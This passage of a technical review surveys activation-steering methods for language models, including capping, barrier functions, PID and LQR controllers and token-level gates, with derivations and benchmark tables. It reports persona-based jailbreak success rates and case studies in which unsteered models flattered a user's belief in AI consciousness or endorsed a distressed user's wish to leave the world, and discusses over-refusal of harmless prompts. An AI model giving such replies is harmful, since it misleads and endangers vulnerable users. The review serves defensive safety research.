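The main test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the three models gave harmful responses to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these attacks, compared with at most 4.5% when asked the harmful questions alone. With the best settings, capping reduced the rate of harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. A 60% reduction from starting rates in that range would still leave 26% to 35% of the attacks successful.

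Lu and colleagues found that the models kept their capability on all four benchmarks they used, which were IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. Some settings raised the scores slightly. However, the team chose the layers and the floor by their results on these same tests, so the reported trade-off is probably somewhat better than a developer would get on new prompts.

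The evidence for long conversations is a handful of case studies. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious, and the unsteered model replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model hedged and guided the user toward healthier behaviour. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model identified the signs of serious distress. Given a jailbreak prompt to act as a broker of insider information, the capped Qwen model still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

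The team replayed the same user messages with and without capping, which makes the answers easy to compare. However, the later messages were replies to a model that had already drifted, so a real user would have replied differently to the capped model. These conversations show that capping can prevent serious failures, but not how often it does.

### The smallest push out of an unwanted region

Capping takes its direction from a difference of averages and its floor from a percentile. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, obtain both from a classifier. Their method, Linear Semantic Control, trains a linear probe at each layer to estimate the probability that a text has some unwanted attribute, such as toxicity. With probe weights $w$, the estimate is $\sigma(w^\top h)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The developer chooses a limit $p$, and the method looks for the shortest push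 $\theta$ that brings the estimate within it:

$$\min_\theta \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sigma\big(w^\top(h+\theta)\big) \le p$$

Because the sigmoid always increases, the constraint is equivalent to $w^\top(h+\theta) \le c$, with $c = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The permitted region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the activation is already there, the shortest push is zero. Otherwise, any part of $\theta$ perpendicular to $w$ would add length without changing the estimate, so the best push has the form $\theta = kw$. The constraint then becomes $w^\top h + k\lVert w\rVert^2 \le c$, and the smallest adjustment that satisfies it makes the two sides equal:

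$$\theta^* = \frac{c - w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Suppose the probe estimates a 60% probability of toxicity and the limit is 1%. The log-odds have to fall from 0.41 to −4.60, a drop of 5. If $w$ has length 5, the push has length 1. An activation at 2% would need a push of length only 0.14.

Setting $v = -w/\lVert w\rVert$ and $\tau = -c/\lVert w\rVert$ makes this identical to the capping rule. The method can also enforce a two-sided range by adding a matching correction for estimates that are too low.

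The push is the smallest possible at each layer, but not necessarily in total. Cheng and Amo Alonso started from the harder problem of minimising the total push over all layers while accounting for how each layer transforms the result. That problem has no closed-form solution, so they solve each layer separately. This method would miss a larger push at an early layer that might have made several later ones unnecessary. The length of a push is also an imperfect measure of how much it interferes with the model, since later layers may amplify a short push in one direction and be unaffected by a long one in another.

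### What "guaranteed in probability" covers

An earlier abstract of this work, *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, described the push as "guaranteed (in-probability)" to steer away from unwanted meanings. The derivation shows that the probe's own estimate is at most $p$ after the push, but it does not establish a limit on how often the model writes toxic text. The current abstract omits the phrase and claims only that activations will lie in the chosen region.

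Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that the guarantee extends to the text if the probe's estimate matches the score of the model's eventual output for every possible activation, but they acknowledge that this condition rarely holds in practice. Even a probe that is well calibrated on ordinary text may not stay calibrated during steering, because it was trained on activations that the model produced naturally, while steering moves activations in a direction certain to lower the probe's estimate.

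Their experiments used Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, with control applied at every layer after the eighth. The probes recognised toxicity with about 90% accuracy and negative sentiment with about 80%. After steering, the activations' scores fell within the requested range for every model and task, which is mathematically guaranteed. Control over the generated text was less exact. Lower limits consistently produced fewer toxic or negative continuations, but even the most extreme limits did not eliminate them.

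Activations can satisfy a probe without the output matching the target, as a test of switching from English to Spanish shows. A language classifier gave Gemma's output an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish on familiar kinds of prompt. This fell to 0.61 on proceedings of the European Parliament and 0.29 on computer code, and Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead. Llama and Mistral scored 0.89 and 0.93 on code. Cheng and Amo Alonso describe their guarantees as holding for inputs like the training data, but their derivation does not depend on where an activation comes from. Gemma's probes must therefore have been satisfied on the code prompts too, even though the output was mostly not Spanish.

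### Barrier functions

Capping waits for a violation and then corrects it. Control engineers who want to keep a car from hitting a wall usually intervene sooner, while it is still approaching. They define a barrier function $B$ that is positive in the safe region and negative outside it, and limit how fast it may fall. In discrete time, the condition is

$$B_{k+1} - B_k \ge -\lambda B_k, \qquad\text{or}\qquad B_{k+1} \ge (1-\lambda)\,B_k$$

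with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A system that starts safe and meets this condition at every step stays safe, because each value is at least a non-negative fraction of the one before. If $B$ is now 0.8, the next value may be as low as 0.56 with $\lambda = 0.3$ and 0.16 with $\lambda = 0.8$. At $\lambda = 1$ the condition only forbids crossing the boundary, and at $\lambda = 0$ it forbids any movement toward it.

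Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) apply this condition to text in *CBF-LLM*. Their system appends each of the most likely next tokens to the text so far and scores the result with a separate sentiment classifier. It sets the probability of any token that fails the condition to zero and rescales the rest, so permitted tokens keep their relative probabilities. In an experiment that required Llama 3 8B to write only positive text, they report that this filter intervened less often than a blacklist that blocks a token only if it would cross the boundary. The filter is closed loop along the token axis, since earlier choices change the text that it scores next. It changes only the token probabilities, so it is not activation steering, and it must run the classifier once for every token it considers.

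Later work applies barriers inside the model. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses classifiers that read a model's activations as barrier functions. It states that this gives no worst-case guarantee, because later layers can turn an activation that the classifier accepts into unsafe text. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) presents a filter that keeps a toxicity score a fixed distance below the threshold. It proves this only for an idealised transformer and makes no claim about deployed models.

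ODESteer, from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, uses a barrier function but not the sparing correction that normally comes with one. Its barrier is the logarithm of how much likelier an activation is among good examples than among bad ones:

$$B(h) = \log\frac{p_+(h)}{p_-(h)}$$

The method moves the activation uphill on $B$ in many small steps, recalculating the direction at each step. If good and bad activations both form round Gaussian clouds of equal spread, the uphill direction is the same everywhere and equals the difference of the two means. Ordinary difference-in-means steering is then the same method with one large step. When the boundary between good and bad activations is curved, the direction changes from step to step, which may help explain ODESteer's gains over one-step methods on standard benchmarks.

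Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem that if $B$ always increases, activations eventually enter the good region and stay there. But ODESteer steers for a fixed length of time, so an activation that starts far from the region may not reach it. An activation that starts well inside the region still gets pushed further in. ODESteer is therefore always-on steering with an adaptive direction, rather than a method that acts only on violations.

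### A gate that rotates

By contrast, Adaptive Angular Steering leaves some activations unchanged, but its correction does not shrink at the boundary. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) choose a plane that contains the refusal direction and rotate each activation's component in that plane to a target angle, which preserves the activation's length. The adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive projection onto the refusal direction, which activations from harmful prompts tend to have.

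Suppose the target angle is 200°, and two activations have the coordinates $(0.01, 1)$ and $(-0.01, 1)$ in the plane, with the refusal direction along the first axis. The adaptive rule moves the first to about $(-0.94, -0.34)$, a distance of 1.6, and leaves the second unchanged. Capping with a floor or ceiling at zero would move one of them by 0.01. The adaptive rule is therefore closer to CAST's on-off gate than to a cap, although unlike CAST it measures and steers along the same direction.

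In tests on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, adaptive rotation, which uses the gate, still produced text with lower and steadier perplexity than constant rotation. The difference was greatest in the two smallest models, which often became incoherent when every activation was rotated. Even with the gate, Qwen2.5 3B lost accuracy on all the benchmarks at target angles between 160° and 280°.

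### Do these schemes interfere less?

Cheng and Amo Alonso say their method has little effect on fluency because it leaves acceptable activations alone and changes others only as much as necessary. The same argument supports capping. It depends on the direction tracking the behaviour the developer cares about and on ordinary activations staying inside the permitted range.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Lu and colleagues had Qwen and the other models play a role in one turn, then asked a harmful question in the next. The projection in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second (r = 0.39 to 0.52), accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful answers very rarely followed projections near the Assistant's end of the axis, which supports using a floor. But they often didn't follow low projections either. The angel and demon roles, for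 example, lie about equally far from the Assistant, so a floor corrects both, even though the demon gives more harmful answers.

The second premise does not hold for capping as Lu and colleagues configured it. They set the floor near the average for default answers, so about half of ordinary answers would fall below it if they are spread evenly around that average. Capping would then act on much of the model's normal behaviour as well as on violations.

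The benchmark scores nevertheless stayed level, more likely because the correction shrinks near the floor than because it is rare. Suppose ordinary answers follow a bell curve. With the floor at the average, half of them get a push, but the average push over all answers is only 0.4 standard deviations. An on-off gate with the same threshold would push that half at full strength. Lowering the floor by two standard deviations would leave ordinary answers almost untouched, cutting the average push almost fiftyfold to 0.0085, but an answer that had drifted four standard deviations below the average would then recover only half the distance.

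The benchmarks may also have missed the tasks where capping interferes most. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models furthest from the Assistant, but none of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play. A novelist who wants a convincing villain needs activations that the floor prevents. The normal range may also differ between kinds of input, and a floor that works in English can fail in other languages.

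## Feedback from layer to layer

Capping at several layers creates feedback, but each cap responds only to the activation it receives. It uses no record of errors at earlier layers and no estimate of how later layers will change its correction. PID Steering adds the record, and Activation-LQR adds the estimate.

### PID Steering: adding up the errors

Nguyen and colleagues start from the average gap between two sets of training prompts. Let $g_k$ be this difference in means at layer $k$, taken as wanted examples (such as non-toxic text) minus unwanted ones. Where ordinary addition uses a multiple of $g_k$, PID Steering adds

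$$u_k = K_p\,g_k + K_i\,\big(g_0 + g_1 + \dots + g_{k-1}\big) + K_d\,\big(g_k - g_{k-1}\big)$$

The proportional term responds to the gap at the current layer. The integral term adds up the gaps at all earlier layers, so the push grows if the gap persists. The derivative term measures the change in the gap from the previous layer, and weakens the push when the gap is already closing.

There are two ways to obtain $g_k$. The non-sequential method measures the gap at every layer of the unsteered model. The sequential method works upward through the layers, steering the unwanted examples at each layer before measuring the gap that remains at the next. Only the sequential gaps therefore reflect steering at lower layers.

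The integral term removes a steady gap that the proportional term alone would leave. Suppose the gap is a single number that starts at 2, and each layer widens it by one unit. With $K_p = 0.5$ and no other terms, each push closes half the gap, or one unit, and the next layer adds that unit back, so the gap stays at 2. With $K_i = 0.1$ as well, the accumulated sum grows until the integral term alone offsets the unit added by each layer. The gap falls to 1.2 after four layers and to about zero after ten, then overshoots by less than 0.1 before settling.

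Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a randomly initialised model with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5 3B. They tracked how much of the initial average gap remained at each layer. With the proportional term alone, the gap levelled off above zero. The integral term brought it to zero after a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced. They also proved stability results for a simplified model of the average gap.

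Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reproduced the result on a model that writes music. The model has only 12 steps along the layer axis, so the integral term has less time to accumulate and needs a higher gain. The right gain also depended on the target. Steering pitch needed a $K_i$ of 0.2, eight times the value for note length.

### A small gain over a strong baseline

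For toxicity, Nguyen and colleagues added the PID terms to Mean Activation Transport (Mean-AcT), which adds difference-in-means vectors at successive layers, and called the combination PID-AcT. They tested on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and averaged the results over ten runs. A classifier and a larger model, QVQ 72B, each judged which continuations were toxic. Both steered rows for each model use sequential gaps.

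| Model | Steering | Toxic, by classifier (%) | Toxic, by QVQ (%) | MMLU | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.17 ± 0.32 | 14.17 ± 0.08 | 53.1 | 13.98 |
| | Mean-AcT | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 3.70 ± 0.14 | 51.8 | 14.92 |
| | PID-AcT | 0.51 ± 0.21 | 3.40 ± 0.04 | 51.3 | 15.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.80 | 15.81 ± 0.09 | 65.3 | 9.06 |
| | Mean-AcT | 1.21 ± 0.41 | 5.73 ± 0.05 | 64.2 | 9.83 |
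| | PID-AcT | 0.72 ± 0.49 | 4.90 ± 0.14 | 64.5 | 9.56 |

PID-AcT cut toxicity about eightfold in both models, but Mean-AcT alone achieved most of that reduction. On Gemma, the classifier's ranges for the two methods overlap heavily. If the margins are standard deviations over the ten runs, the methods differ by 1.8 standard errors on Gemma and 2.4 on Llama, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The methods differ more clearly in QVQ's scores. On Gemma, measuring the gaps sequentially reduced toxicity more than the PID terms did. Non-sequential Mean-AcT scored 1.12%, the sequential step removed 0.44 points, and the PID terms removed another 0.17.

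Skifstad and colleagues reran the comparison and did not reproduce PID-AcT's advantage over Mean-AcT. Gemma's toxicity was 0.50 ± 0.24% with Mean-AcT and 0.86 ± 0.36% with PID-AcT, and the two methods were nearly equal on Llama. The two teams may have used different sampling and tuning settings, so the rerun doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that any benefit from PID-AcT's extra terms is small enough to be masked by such differences.

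### Is PID Steering closed loop?

Nguyen and colleagues call PID Steering a "closed-loop design". Skifstad and colleagues dispute this label because PID Steering computes its control signals offline. Eshraghi and colleagues accept the label, describing the method as a feedback controller across layers that regulates the steering magnitude at every token. Prokopiou and colleagues apply the layer-wise formula but use "closed-loop" only for a second controller, which measures their music model's features during generation.

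Separating how the vectors are built from how they are used resolves most of the disagreement. Sequential construction is a closed loop because the gap measured at layer 10 includes the effect of the pushes at layers 1 to 9 and helps set the push at layer 10. Non-sequential construction has no loop even at the building stage, since it only takes weighted sums of gaps recorded from an unsteered model.

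The objection by Skifstad and colleagues holds when PID-AcT is in use, however the vectors were built, because the method adds the stored $u_k$ at each layer regardless of what the user's prompt produces there. The magnitude is also the same at every token, so the description by Eshraghi and colleagues fits the sequential construction of the vectors better than their use.

Because of this distinction, the integral term in PID Steering removes a persistent error from the average of the training prompts, but not necessarily from any particular prompt. In the one-number example, if a new prompt's gap widens by two units per layer instead of one, the stored pushes still cancel only one unit per layer, so the gap keeps growing, reaching about 20 after 20 layers. An integral controller that measured this prompt's own gap would bring it within 0.2 of zero by the eleventh layer.

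PID Steering produces a vector, which another operation has to apply. If that operation is ablation at every layer, the finished method measures the user's activations and closes a loop. But the loop comes from the ablation, and the integral term still contains only training errors.

Closed-loop control during use requires an error measured on the current input. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* defines this error as a target minus the concept's value at each moment of a robot's task. For language models, Skifstad and colleagues built Setpoint-PID, which applies a PID controller to the live error $\beta^* - v^\top h$. They intended it as a baseline for their own method, Activation-LQR, but it is also the fairest test of what live measurement adds to PID Steering.

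### Activation-LQR: allowing for later layers

Activation-LQR adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a 1960 method for controlling a linear system with as little effort as possible. It does most of its computation before receiving a prompt.

The first step is to choose a setpoint for each layer. Skifstad and colleagues take the difference in means at layer $k$, call its length $\mu_k$, and rescale it to a direction $v_k$ of length one. The target feature strength is then

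$$\beta_k^* = \lambda\,\mu_k$$

Activations differ in size between layers, so a single setpoint would be too high at some layers and too low at others. Each layer's setpoint is instead $\lambda\mu_k$, and a developer adjusts only $\lambda$. If $\mu_k$ is 5 at one layer and 20 at another, $\lambda = 1.5$ gives setpoints of 7.5 and 30. The scale of $\lambda$ is somewhat arbitrary, because $\mu_k$ is the wanted examples' average feature strength minus the unwanted examples' average. Setting $\lambda = 1$ therefore matches typical wanted text only if the unwanted average is zero.

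Next comes a linear approximation of each layer. Skifstad and colleagues run the layer at the average activation of the wanted examples and compute its Jacobian $A_k$, a matrix that lists how much each output number changes for a small change in each input number. If $\delta_k$ is an activation's deviation from its target, then

$$\delta_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\delta_k + u_k$$

where $u_k$ is the push. This covers only the final token's activation, the one that determines the next word. The approximation ignores the effect of that word on later ones.

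The regulator then balances error against effort by minimising

$$J = \delta_T^\top Q_T\,\delta_T + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\big(\delta_k^\top Q_k\,\delta_k + u_k^\top R_k\,u_k\big)$$

Larger entries in $Q$ make deviations more expensive and lead to stronger steering. Larger entries in $R$ make the pushes themselves more expensive. The solution is $u_k = -K_k\delta_k$, and a calculation that starts at the last layer and works backward supplies the gains:

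$$K_k = (S_{k+1}+R_k)^{-1}S_{k+1}A_k$$

$$S_k = A_k^\top\big(S_{k+1} - S_{k+1}(S_{k+1}+R_k)^{-1}S_{k+1}\big)A_k + Q_k, \qquad S_T = Q_T$$

The matrix $S_{k+1}$ measures the total penalty that a deviation at layer $k+1$ will incur from there to the end, even with the best later corrections. The controller uses it to take later layers into account. Suppose each activation is a single number and every weight in $Q$ and $R$ is 1. If the last layer passes deviations through unchanged, the gain at the layer before it is 0.6. If the last layer doubles them, that gain rises to 0.75, because an uncorrected deviation would incur a larger penalty.

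While the model runs, the controller measures the feature strength at each layer, subtracts it from the setpoint, and applies

$$u_k = \big(\beta_k^* - v_k^\top h_k\big)\,K_k v_k$$

The gains $K_k$ are fixed, but the push at each layer depends on the model's activation on the user's prompt, which includes the effects of pushes at lower layers. Activation-LQR is therefore closed loop across layers, in use as well as in design. It is only approximately optimal, partly because the rule applied during use responds only to the deviation along $v_k$, while the cost function covers deviations in every direction.

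Both $K_k$ and $v_k$ are fixed, so their product $K_k v_k$ can be stored as a single vector. The controller measures the activation along one direction and pushes it along $K_k v_k$, much as AlphaSteer measures along one direction and pushes along another. Information about later layers affects only the direction and size of $K_k v_k$. Skifstad and colleagues instead report storing the full matrices, which take 2.0 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B. The products for one behaviour would take less than a megabyte.

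### How linear are the layers?

Activation-LQR reuses one Jacobian per layer across prompts because computing new ones for each prompt would be far too slow. This works only if a layer responds to small changes in much the same way whatever text it is processing.

To test this, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, from different prompts, and compared them in pairs. Their similarity score is 1 if the strongest responses of two Jacobians point in the same directions and have the same relative strengths. On unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle. On prompts that were all about clouds, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. They used random matrices as a baseline for chance agreement. Results were similar for three models from the Llama and Qwen families.

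The score supports the approximation only indirectly. It compares the directions of a layer's output changes, but not the input changes that produce them. Two Jacobians could have a score of 1 and still map a change along $v_k$ to different outputs, and the controller depends on that mapping. Caution is also needed in the middle layers, since Activation-LQR steers there too.

A second experiment tested the approximation by having the controller guide one prompt's activations toward a path recorded from another. In one case, it started from Japanese text and aimed for the path of a prompt about code. Tracking remained stable on such inputs and on jailbreak prompts, although the theoretical limit on the error became looser. Live measurement probably helps, because if a layer responds differently than its stored Jacobian predicts, the next layer's measurement includes the resulting error and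 the controller can correct part of it.

### Toxicity: large reductions, at a price in fluency

The main toxicity test again used RealToxicityPrompts, with five runs of 1,000 prompts. Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method for both low toxicity and varied wording. They used Mistral 7B to compute perplexity over the prompts and continuations together.

| Model | Steering | Toxic (%) | MMLU | Perplexity |
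|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.16 | 54.5 | 8.95 |
| | ActAdd | 1.10 | 35.8 | 11.42 |
| | PID-AcT | 0.86 | 54.0 | 8.20 |
| | Setpoint-PID | 0.80 | 53.2 | 11.68 |
| | Activation-LQR | 0.18 | 53.6 | 12.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.14 | 66.0 | 6.74 |
| | ActAdd | 0.56 | 47.8 | 12.56 |
| | PID-AcT | 0.70 | 66.8 | 7.59 |
| | Setpoint-PID | 0.66 | 65.8 | 8.10 |
| | Activation-LQR | 0.12 | 67.1 | 8.35 |
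| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 3.26 | 79.4 | 8.30 |
| | ActAdd | 0.16 | 61.2 | 10.81 |
| | PID-AcT | 3.52 | 78.5 | 8.99 |
| | Setpoint-PID | 0.60 | 78.6 | 8.17 |
| | Activation-LQR | 0.12 | 78.5 | 9.01 |

Activation-LQR had the lowest toxicity in all three models and kept MMLU within about a point of the unsteered score. On Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell from 5.14% to 0.12%. Fluency fell most in Gemma 2 2B, where perplexity rose by 37%, and in Qwen2.5 3B, where it rose from 9.0 to 22.4. Vectors made from RealToxicityPrompts also worked on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, where they reduced toxicity in Llama 3 8B from 7.18% to 0.24%.

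Live measurement explains only part of this. Setpoint-PID, which measures live, and PID-AcT had nearly equal toxicity on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but Setpoint-PID was less fluent. On Qwen2.5 14B, PID-AcT had no useful effect, while Setpoint-PID cut toxicity by four fifths. Setpoint-PID could also fail badly in small models. It reduced Llama 3.2 1B's toxicity to 0.04% but raised its perplexity from 8.9 to 192. Activation-LQR reached the same toxicity in that model with a perplexity of 11.9. This comparison is the clearest evidence for taking later layers into account.

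Another comparison used only highly toxic prompts and varied $\lambda$. At the same $\lambda$, up to 1.5, Setpoint-PID reduced toxicity more than Activation-LQR. Skifstad and colleagues see Activation-LQR's advantage at extreme targets, since Setpoint-PID's output became incoherent in most models from $\lambda = 2$. But the same $\lambda$ doesn't steer equally strongly in both methods, because Activation-LQR deliberately leaves some error uncorrected to keep its interventions small. Comparing settings that give similar toxicity is more informative.

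Which controller reduces toxicity more depends on the model. In Gemma 2 9B, Setpoint-PID with $\lambda = 1$ brought toxicity to 1.0%, and 63% of the word pairs in its output were distinct. Activation-LQR needed $\lambda = 2.5$ to reach 1.5%, with 56% distinct. In Llama 3 8B, the same settings gave 2.7% toxicity and 54% distinct pairs for Setpoint-PID, and 1.3% and 55% for Activation-LQR. Variety is a poor measure of quality, since gibberish is varied too, but these figures don't show a general advantage for the more elaborate controller.

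Both live controllers also slow the model down. Llama 3 8B generated 47 tokens per second without steering, 34 with Activation-LQR and 35 with Setpoint-PID. ActAdd made no measurable difference to its speed.

### Truthfulness: better answers, less knowledge

The truthfulness score is the share of TruthfulQA answers that are truthful multiplied by the share that are informative. The table also includes ODESteer, which follows a barrier function uphill in small steps.

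| Steering | Gemma 2 2B: score | MMLU | Llama 3 8B: score | MMLU | Qwen2.5 14B: score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 51.9 | 46.2 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 78.8 |
| ActAdd | 59.0 | 35.3 | 59.1 | 46.6 | 55.9 | 61.0 |
| PID-AcT | 58.1 | 53.2 | 58.1 | 66.4 | 53.3 | 80.2 |
| ODESteer | 63.5 | 52.9 | 62.4 | 59.6 | 71.6 | 78.1 |
| Setpoint-PID | 58.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 | 64.4 | 61.5 | 75.9 |
| Activation-LQR | 67.8 | 48.8 | 63.6 | 65.0 | 76.3 | 71.7 |

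Activation-LQR had the highest truthfulness score on each model, but on Llama its lead over Setpoint-PID is within the margin of error. On Qwen2.5 14B, it raised the score from 53.2 to 76.3, while MMLU fell from 78.8 to 71.7. ODESteer achieved about four fifths of that gain and lost less than one MMLU point. On Qwen2.5 32B, Activation-LQR raised the truthfulness score from 55.3 to 84.7, while MMLU fell from 82.8 to 75.4. For many uses, the gain in truthfulness may not justify the loss of factual knowledge.

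PID-AcT's truthfulness results for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B are identical to the last digit, including the error margins, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying mistake. The team also made the steering vectors from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has the same questions as the version used for testing. This probably inflates the scores of every method that learned from those examples, and the results don't show how much truthfulness would improve on new questions.

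### One setpoint for every prompt

Setpoint-PID and Activation-LQR are closed loop, but they steer every prompt, so they are not conditional in the way CAST is. If an activation is already past the setpoint, they push it back toward the unwanted side.

This hardly matters for toxicity, since nobody wants toxic text in any answer and the setpoint is high enough that few activations are past it. The same is true of making a model write about a chosen subject. Skifstad and colleagues steered stories toward football and churches at once by tracking two setpoints. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the share of stories about football from 14% to 90% and the share about churches from 2% to 62%.

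For refusal, however, a controller with a high setpoint would move a request for a cake recipe toward the same refusal strength as a request for bomb-making instructions. In one respect this is worse than a constant push, which keeps the harmful request further along the refusal direction than the harmless one. A controller that tracks its setpoint more closely removes more of that difference, so more accurate feedback can't fix over-refusal if the setpoint is wrong for harmless prompts.

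A developer could give harmful and harmless prompts different setpoints, or put a gate like CAST's in front of the controller. The gate would determine whether to steer, and the feedback would determine how strongly. If the gate flagged a harmless prompt by mistake, the controller would keep steering the activations toward refusal until they reached the setpoint.

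## Feedback from token to token

Setpoint-PID and Activation-LQR make all their corrections for a token before the model picks the next token. They then start again from the lowest steered layer, with no record of how the answer is going. To track the answer as it develops, a controller has to take measurements from token to token.

### Why the prompt is not enough

A gate can classify a prompt correctly and still be wrong about the answer, because the prompt doesn't determine which tokens will be sampled. For example, "Where is the capital of the United States?" contains nothing false, but a model may answer it correctly or say Paris. In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to estimate from a model's activations whether it was being truthful. When the classifiers were given only the questions in TruthfulQA, their estimates clustered between 0.3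 and 0.5, too close together to show which questions needed steering.

The effect of steering can also change partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B off topic and found that it sometimes interrupted itself with "wait, that's not right" and went back to the original question while the steering was still on. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) reports that constant steering toward faster speech compounds in a voice-cloning model, because the model treats its own steered speech as the voice to continue. The paper proposes setting the feature strength to a target at every step, so that the correction shrinks to zero once the speech reaches the right pace.

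### Steering only some of the tokens

Once a controller takes a measurement at every token, it can also decide at every token whether to steer. Eshraghi and colleagues write the choice as

$$h_t' = h_t + m_t\,\alpha v$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the gate steers token $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The steering budget is the expected share of tokens with $m_t = 1$. If two gates have the same budget, vector and strength, they differ only in which tokens they steer. The budget is an average over many answers, so a gate can leave one answer alone and steer most of another.

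*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara et al., 2026) tests the simplest gate, which steers each token at random with a fixed probability. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens gave over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Inducing fear or sadness required steering more tokens, with 70% giving over 75% of the full effect. Perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. A random gate is open loop because it uses no measurements, and its success shows that much of the steering in an always-on method is redundant, probably because a steered token stays in the context and influences later tokens even when they aren't steered.

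### A gate without memory and a gate with it

Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) spends the budget on the tokens furthest from the wanted behaviour. Let $u$ be the steering vector, reversed if $\alpha$ is negative, so that a larger $u^\top h_t$ always means closer to the target. Then

$$m_t = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad u^\top h_t \le \tau$$

and the threshold $\tau$ is set so that the gate meets its budget on a calibration set. CFP has no memory, so it treats a one-word dip and the tenth low reading in a row alike.

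Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds a memory. It first rescales the reading to a number $s_t$, which counts standard deviations above or below the calibration average. It then computes the error from a setpoint $s^*$, a running average of recent errors, and a steering probability:

$$e_t = s^* - s_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\rho)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \rho\, e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$$

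CLABS limits $p_t$ to between 0 and 1 and steers the token with that probability. The gain $\kappa_p$ sets how strongly $p_t$ responds to the current error, and $\kappa_i$ sets how strongly it responds to the running average. Engineers call this average a leaky integral because old errors fade from it instead of accumulating. The bias $p_0$ serves the same purpose as CFP's threshold, and calibration adjusts it to meet the budget.

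The published settings are $\kappa_p = 1$, $\kappa_i = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.2$ and $s^* = 0.75$. With a bias of −0.4, CLABS steers half the time when readings stay at the calibration average. The table covers six tokens, including an isolated dip in the reading at one token and a sustained dip over three. CFP's threshold is the average reading. For simplicity, the readings are fixed in advance, although a successful push would raise the later ones.

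| Token | Reading $s_t$ | Error $e_t$ | Running average $\bar e_t$ | CLABS steers with probability | CFP steers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 | No |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.59 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | No |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.62 | Yes |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 6 | −0.2 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.66 | Yes |

The same reading gives a higher probability at token 6 than at token 2 because the text has been lagging for longer. The difference is modest. If the readings stayed at −0.2 indefinitely, the probability would level off at 0.74. At these settings, the probability depends mostly on the current token's reading and less on the memory.

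Raising the setpoint does not make CLABS steer more overall. An increase of one unit would add 1.2 to every steering probability once the running average had settled, but calibration would then lower the bias by 1.2 to keep to the budget, leaving the probabilities where they were. CLABS can still vary when it steers within that budget.

### What careful timing achieves

Eshraghi and colleagues compared the gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering for less toxicity, more fear or more sadness. They built each steering vector by adding up the directions of the ten sparse autoencoder features that best marked the behaviour, and applied it at one middle layer. The baselines included the random gate and two gates that steer when the model's next-word prediction is uncertain. Every gate used the same vector, strength and corrections, and on the test prompts the share of tokens steered stayed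 within four percentage points of the budget.

CFP and CLABS changed behaviour more than the other gates in all six combinations of model and target. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of the random and uncertainty gates. CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the full shift in fear and sadness while steering about half the tokens. The gates' effects converged at larger budgets because nearly every token was steered.

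To check how steering against toxicity affects ordinary answers, the team applied it to Gemma on 200 AlpacaEval instructions. Two other language models judged each answer against the unsteered one, and a win rate above 50% favours steering. All the gates in the table have a budget of one half.

| Gate | Perplexity | Win rate, GPT-5 mini (%) | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | – | – |
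| Every token | 41.2 | 43.2 | 44.9 |
| Random | 30.2 | 50.1 | 52.3 |
| When uncertain | 28.1 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| CFP | 24.5 | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2 | 55.6 |

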